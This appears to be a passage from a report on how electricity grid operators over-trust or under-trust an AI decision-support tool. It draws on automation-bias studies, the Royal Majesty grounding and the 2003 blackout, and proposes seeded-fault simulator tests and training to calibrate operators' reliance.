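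Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases experts abandoned a correct initial assessment after receiving wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

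People can also follow wrong advice partway. A standard measure, the weight of advice, is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

In a hypothetical case, an operator expects line 12 to reach 98 per cent of its rating, the AI forecasts 108 and the operator settles on 103. The operator has moved half of the way towards the AI's forecast, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people move about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice on average, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54 per cent. In their study, experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and more under time pressure. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement relied on it less. A log of accepted and rejected proposals would not show this influence, because an operator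 can reject the AI's remedy after moving halfway towards its forecast.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always trust AI too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that did this found much weaker bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show what they would have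 done with a wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review of systems that combine people and AI, which found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

Professionals do not necessarily accept whatever an AI proposes. Grid operators are experts with a stake in the result, like the participants in the studies with reassuring results, but they also handle several tasks at once under time pressure, like the participants in the studies with worrying results. Each grid company has to measure which of these conditions affects its own operators more.

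### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the error to an antenna cable.

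About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two small codes, "DR" and "SOL", on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. For more than 34 hours the ship drifted off course while the map display showed it on track.

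The officers' checks repeated the error. Every hour they plotted the ship's position by hand, but they used figures from the same GPS receiver. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but the two agreed because both now relied on the same compass and speed readings. The officers could have discovered the error by checking Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, but they treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

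As the ship neared land, the chief officer assumed that a radar echo was the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, without seeing the buoy. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain it had been sighted, later explaining that the GPS had shown the ship on track. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing.

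The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. The accident is better evidence about trust than most because the second officer's testimony links a belief about the GPS to a decision. The trust had a basis, since the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. But the NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system, its operating procedures and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. Officers who trusted the GPS less would also have found nothing wrong if they had relied on the hourly plots. One accident also cannot show how often crews with the same trust in GPS arrive safely.

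### The silent alarms of 2003

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio got no on-screen message that their alarms had stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) notes that the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. Most of the other software kept working and collecting correct readings, which operators could have scanned by hand if they had known they needed to.

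There were indirect clues. Terminals in several substations failed from about 14:20. Charts in the control room went flat when both servers were down, and screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Like the neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and the organisations coordinating the regional grid reported signs of trouble, but the operators judged these reports against an outdated picture of the grid.

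At 15:42 a control room operator told the computer staff about the alarms. They discussed a full restart, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even fewer tools. Shortly after 16:00 the blackout spread across an area with about 50 million people.

This case is weaker evidence of over-trust than the grounding, because investigators can only infer the operators' trust from their behaviour. The alarm system had also failed before, so the operators had some reason to doubt it. Better monitoring could hardly have prevented the first of the three major line failures, because that line touched a tree while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The Task Force also blamed inadequate tree trimming and a poor understanding of the system. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed might still have reduced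 the load on the remaining lines in time.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Practice with failures has good experimental support. In the studies that Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. In their own second experiment, failures affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did. The effect may not last, since the students in Inagaki's driving simulator soon rated their alert highly again after it failed. The grid company should therefore repeat the exercises, perhaps every few months, and vary the type of failure.

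It also helps to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance.

Explanations from an AI do not always reduce over-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An operator can check a picture of the predicted flow on each line more easily than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

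In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If operators can accept an AI's proposed remedy with one click but must write a reason to reject it, the design encourages them to accept.

Showing operators how confident the AI is can help if the confidence figure changes with the situation. In a 2006 simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw a continuously updated confidence figure for an icing aid had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. This works only if the figure is accurate, and the AI's figures may be too high in storms.

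Periods of manual work address both complacency and loss of skill. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who briefly did a monitoring task by hand were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge suggested some hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. The grid company leaves one in ten ordinary overloads to people. If it has 20 operators, each would handle less than one of these a year, so most of their practice would have to be in a simulator.

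No controlled trial has tested independent indications, but the accidents strongly support using them, and they work even if operators' attitudes do not change. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. It also wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silences them, and engineers to trace the effects of every possible component failure in advance. For line 12, a sensor on the line itself could feed a separate panel that bypasses the AI's data. The alert has to be easy to use. In 2003 the regional coordinator's system registered line failures in Ohio, but its operators missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each alarm referred to.

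Accountability has the least consistent support. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, similar instructions made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more. Warning operators that they will answer for mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for giving them time and a usable display. If the company uses accountability, it should ask operators to explain how they checked a remedy, whether or not it worked.

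### Testing operators with seeded faults

The duty on automation bias in EU law sets no minimum for how many wrong proposals operators must catch, so the company has to choose its own. It can then test operators with seeded faults, which are wrong proposals that engineers place among correct ones in a simulator.

If the company wants evidence that operators catch at least 90 per cent of wrong remedies, it can test them on 29 independent cases and check that they catch every one. Operators who catch exactly 90 per cent of wrong remedies would catch all n with probability 0.9^n, which is 0.052 for 28 cases and 0.047 for 29. Operators with a lower detection rate would catch all 29 less than one time in 20, so a perfect result supports a rate of at least 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

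| Faults missed | Faults needed to support a rate of at least 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The company must choose the number of faults and the permitted misses before the test starts. If it keeps adding faults until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds. Good operators can also fail the test, because a group that catches 95 per cent of faults has only about a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. One miss therefore does not prove there is a problem. To support a rate of 95 per cent, operators would have to catch 59 faults out of 59.

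An operator who rejects every proposal would catch every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test must measure both how often operators catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. If 29 of 160 proposals are wrong, roughly the AI's estimated error rate in storms, the company should count how many of the 131 correct proposals operators reject as well as how many errors they catch. At five minutes per review, the test takes more than 13 hours, so it has to run over several sessions.

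Spreading the faults across 20 operators saves time but measures only the group's performance. If 18 operators catch every fault and two catch half, the group's rate is 95 per cent, but line 12 is poorly protected whenever one of those two is on duty. The faults also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Engineers can take them from the log and the parallel run, and include remedies that are based on frozen data or would leave the grid unable to survive another failure. Obvious faults, such as a remedy that cuts off half a city, would inflate the score because they are easy to catch.

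Operators who know that a session contains faults will probably check more. There seems to be no direct test of this with grid operators, but in the experiments people checked more after seeing an aid fail, and a warning could well have a similar effect. Operators also learn to expect faults when one proposal in six is faulty. In ordinary weather the AI makes about one mistake in 90 proposals, so a realistic session would contain hardly any.

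Airport security avoids part of this problem by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners know that this happens but not when, and they find out afterwards which weapons were fake. A fake weapon delays screening by only a few seconds, but a planted error on a live grid could do much more harm, so the company should plant faults only in the simulator. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The company can tell operators that only some simulator sessions contain faults, without saying which.

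The result still has to carry over to normal shifts, and the software's logs can show whether it does. Suppose operators catch 95 per cent of wrong remedies when they open the power-flow display and 10 per cent when they do not. If they open it for every proposal in the simulator but for only 40 per cent on the live grid, the detection rate falls from 95 to 44 per cent:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.44.

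These rates are illustrative. A company that finds such a gap should not assume that the approval step catches errors as often as it did in testing. It could have the software open the power-flow display with every proposal, then repeat the test to see whether operators read the display.

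## When operators trust the AI too little

Operators protect the grid when they reject a wrong remedy, but if they reject a good one, they have to find another while the line heats up. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them. Companies can easily overlook such disuse because logs record what the operator did but not what the rejected proposal would have achieved.

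### The cost of rejecting a good remedy

The ten-minute time budget for a handover on line 12 allows the operator two and a half minutes to choose from the AI's prepared options, and the response is complete at 17:09:30, before the 17:10 deadline. If the operator ignores the options and spends six minutes looking for a remedy by hand, the response isn't complete until 17:13. To meet the deadline, the operator would then have to start the fallback by 17:05:30 and cut wind generation, although a cheaper remedy was already on the screen. The search also adds work at a busy moment and takes attention away from other lines.

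Distrust of forecasts uses up safety margin in a similar way. If the load on line 12 rises steadily from 91 per cent at 17:00 to 108 per cent at 17:20, it passes 100 per cent just before 17:11. An operator who waits for the meter to confirm the forecast has nine minutes left instead of 20. By then it is too late for redispatch, which takes twelve minutes to have an effect. (All these figures are illustrative.)

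### Staying in manual control

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant did before severe accidents. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain why they stayed with manual control.

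Self-confidence might explain why some operators keep manual control even as the plant deteriorates. In Lee's model of the pasteurisation experiments, operators choose automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so those who remain more confident in themselves will continue by hand.

A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted out faulty products with an aid that was right either 90 or 70 per cent of the time. The task was meant to be hard enough that people working alone would perform between the two. Students had about as much confidence in themselves as trust in the better aid, although it outperformed them. But their trust affected how much they relied on the aid, while their self-confidence did not. Unlike Lee's operators,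 who either handed over a whole task or kept it, the students made every decision themselves after seeing the aid's advice.

A grid company should not assume that struggling operators will ask for help. If an operator's manual fix has not reduced the flow on line 12 by a set time, the screen could show the AI's current proposal again.

### False alarms and early errors

Engineers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a dangerous event, which produces many false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer review studies in which people who had experienced frequent false alarms responded to alarms more slowly and less often, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* also reports that frequent, unspecific alerts can cause alert fatigue and low trust.

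Discounting such warnings can be sensible, as it was for the line 12 operators when about five warnings in six were false. If engineers then reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent of safe cases without missing more overloads, about half of the warnings are true. Operators who ignore the warnings as often as before now trust them too little. (These figures are illustrative.)

A single visible error can also do lasting damage to trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. In a control room, which operators see an early error would depend on luck. At a success rate of 0.989, an operator has about a 20 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong remedy in the first 20 ordinary cases. If 20 operators each see different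 cases, about four of them will start with a worse impression of the same AI.

### Distrust that spreads between functions

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes a theory that people treat several automated aids as a single system, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in nearby aids. The effect may depend on how similar the aids are. When people supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different jobs, they lost trust only in the one that had become less reliable. The grid company could therefore show warnings and remedies in separate parts of the screen, each with its own record.

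### Poor tools, professional standing and blame

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators saw automation as essential because the grid is becoming more volatile, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Too many tools, some of them outdated, had made them hesitant. Twelve expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about them. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools. They complained that new systems arrived without a proper introduction, that users had little say in the design, and that faults took too long to fix.

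These operators were mostly not hostile to automation, and one said that more reliable tools would win more acceptance. The sample is small, though, and a questionnaire cannot show whether they reject good advice at work. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a student thesis based on three interviews, also concludes that people form trust in an operational AI before it is deployed. A new AI may therefore start with the reputation of the software it replaces.

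Some people may resist AI because it threatens their professional standing. According to Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland*, many employees in the general workforce see AI as a potential threat to their professional identity. One of the Nordic operators worried that more automation would mainly teach operators to find bugs and study algorithms, and doubted that they wanted those skills. Neither source shows that such worries lead operators to reject correct proposals.

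Unclear liability can cause disuse even when operators trust the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's remedies are wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the operator's own in 10, and that managers assign 10 units of blame for following the AI into a mistake but only 2 for a mistake made under the standing procedure. The operator's expected blame per case is then 0.5 with the AI and 0.2 without it, so ignoring the AI is safer for the operator's career even though it produces twice as many mistakes. The risk is real at the Israeli dairy, where three of the five employees interviewed held an operator fully responsible for obeying a false alert.

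Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that their students may have used the aids badly partly because nobody had divided responsibility between person and machine. This explanation concerns the division of work more than legal liability. A company that suspects this cause should rewrite its rule on blame before trying to change operators' attitudes.

### An experiment with a grid operator's tool

Contingency analysis checks whether a grid could survive the loss of any single piece of equipment. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, an early-stage tool that uses a neural network to recommend remedies for the problems this analysis finds. One expert participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, with and without ACAT. The researchers recorded completion time, heart rate, workload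 ratings and trust. They also scored how much the participant changed the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits.

In five scenarios, average trust in ACAT was between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. In the first scenario, the participant rated ACAT about as reliable and competent as the procedures, but these ratings soon fell. The participant took longer with ACAT in four scenarios and avoided using it in many.

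Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that ACAT sometimes helped anyway. In one scenario, the penalty for changes to the grid was 182 with the tool and 369 without it, although the participant took almost twice as long with it. The participant had already solved the scenario once, and a repeat without ACAT had a penalty of 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The participant also had good reasons for doubt. ACAT too often recommended load shedding, a last resort that cuts off customers. The participant solved every scenario without shedding load. The tool did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, and it identified substations by numbers that operators would have to translate into names. The participant said they had too little time with ACAT to learn how reliable it was.

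Self-confidence caused a different problem. In one scenario with ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution on the study console but left out a step on the main console, confident that a single action would be enough, and some equipment remained outside its limits. The participant still gave their own performance the highest rating in every scenario. With only one participant, the experiment cannot show how common any of this is, but a grid company could use the same combination of measures with its own operators.

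TenneT's operators were more positive about GridOptions. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh et al., 2025) tested it with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Their trust score averaged 69 out of 100, and the three who rated its usability gave it 92. The tool shows evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. But the test included no poor advice, so it is unclear whether this design helps operators reject bad options as well as accept good ones.

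### Remedies that make trust more accurate

T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* describes an industry panel where US utility leaders said that success with AI would depend less on the technology than on building trust. A company that makes trust its goal can easily end up with operators who trust the AI too much. A remedy for under-trust should lead operators to accept more correct proposals without accepting more wrong ones. The company can check this with seeded faults in the simulator.

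| | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 70% | 20% |
| After operators study the AI's successes and failures | 90% | 20% |
| After a demonstration of its best cases | 90% | 60% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Staff at a mid-sized European energy company wanted AI **introduced gradually** into their existing work, and preferred tools that make suggestions over tools that make decisions. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 group interviews with 15 of the company's employees, from which the Tampere University researchers identified 41 possible uses of AI. The researchers gave priority to reporting and document search, partly because the data already existed and employees could review the results. The interviews covered functions such as finance and trading as well as network operations. They did not measure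 trust or reliance, so they don't show whether gradual introduction produces well-calibrated trust.

For line 12, the company could introduce warnings first, then diagnosis, then remedies, and show operators the graded results before each step. The company should include difficult cases from the start, because radiologists whose AI began with ten correct suggestions later followed many wrong ones.

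Explanations do not always increase operators' reliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports two studies in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow. Wenskovitch and colleagues also doubt that transparency alone would have built trust in ACAT. When ACAT recommended unnecessary load shedding, a clearer explanation would not have made the recommendation any better, so the developers needed to improve the recommendations themselves.

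Disclosing error rates can also raise trust without making it depend on what the rates are. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned the false-alarm rate of a target recognition system trusted it more, but their trust was the same whether the rate was high or low. Overall reliability was the same in both cases, so equal trust was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the company should test whether operators use the figures it gives them.

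*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* cites research showing that people tend to trust a system more when they can adjust it. The same research is ambiguous about how trust depends on the amount of control the automation has. Letting operators adjust the AI's remedies does not make the AI more reliable. An adjustment improves a remedy only when the operator contributes something useful, such as removing a switching step at a substation where a crew is working. The company should therefore grade adjusted remedies alongside the AI's originals.

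**Training on when the AI fails** seems to be the best way to make operators' trust more accurate, provided they also see when it succeeds. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the better aid, their use of it, and how well student and aid performed together. It did not reduce their use of the poorer aid, so feedback corrected underuse but not overuse.

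On a live grid, operators who reject a remedy the AI suggests never see how it would have turned out. The company could replay rejected remedies in the simulator each month and show operators the results, including cases where they were right to refuse. It should group the cases by weather and function, so that operators learn where the AI is weak instead of forming one opinion of the whole system.

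### Telling justified doubt from under-trust

Skilled operators trust some tools more than others. *Trustworthy AI (2025)*, a field study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers continually refine their judgment of how far they can trust their tools as part of their daily work. A company that treated all doubt about a tool as resistance would lose a safeguard.

An auditor can first compare an operator's expectations with the trustworthiness estimate for the same conditions. An operator who expects 70 correct remedies in 100 under-trusts the AI in ordinary weather, where the estimate's lower bound is 97. In storms, the AI has been right in 17 of 20 cases and the lower bound is 67, so the evidence doesn't show that an operator who expects 70 under-trusts it.

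The next step is to look at which proposals the operator rejects. Suppose two operators review the same 100 storm proposals in the simulator, 18 of which are wrong, and each operator rejects 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 15 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 5 of 82 | 16 of 82 |
| Accepted proposals that are correct | 77 of 80 | 66 of 80 |

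*Illustrative figures.*

Both operators have the same rejection rate, but operator A rejects wrong proposals much more often than correct ones. Operator B rejects both at nearly the same rate, so the remedies B accepts are hardly more reliable than the AI's proposals as a whole. B needs practice in recognising wrong remedies, which simply encouraging B to trust the AI more would not provide.

The auditor should also have engineers grade what each operator did after rejecting the AI's proposal, without knowing which remedies came from operators and which from the AI. Rejecting a correct proposal does little harm if the operator's own remedy was equally good and took effect in time. If operators' remedies are consistently better than the AI's in certain conditions, the company should restrict the AI in those conditions until engineers have found the fault.

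During a shift, operators have no graded results to consult, but they can ask themselves why they doubt the AI's recommendation. If the reason is that the AI has no information about the crew at the substation, a colleague can check this by phone. A mistake the AI made last month is weak evidence about the present case unless the conditions are similar. Operators can also ask whether they would reject the same remedy if an experienced colleague had proposed it. If they would not, and there is time, they should run the remedy through the separate power-flow calculation before rejecting it.
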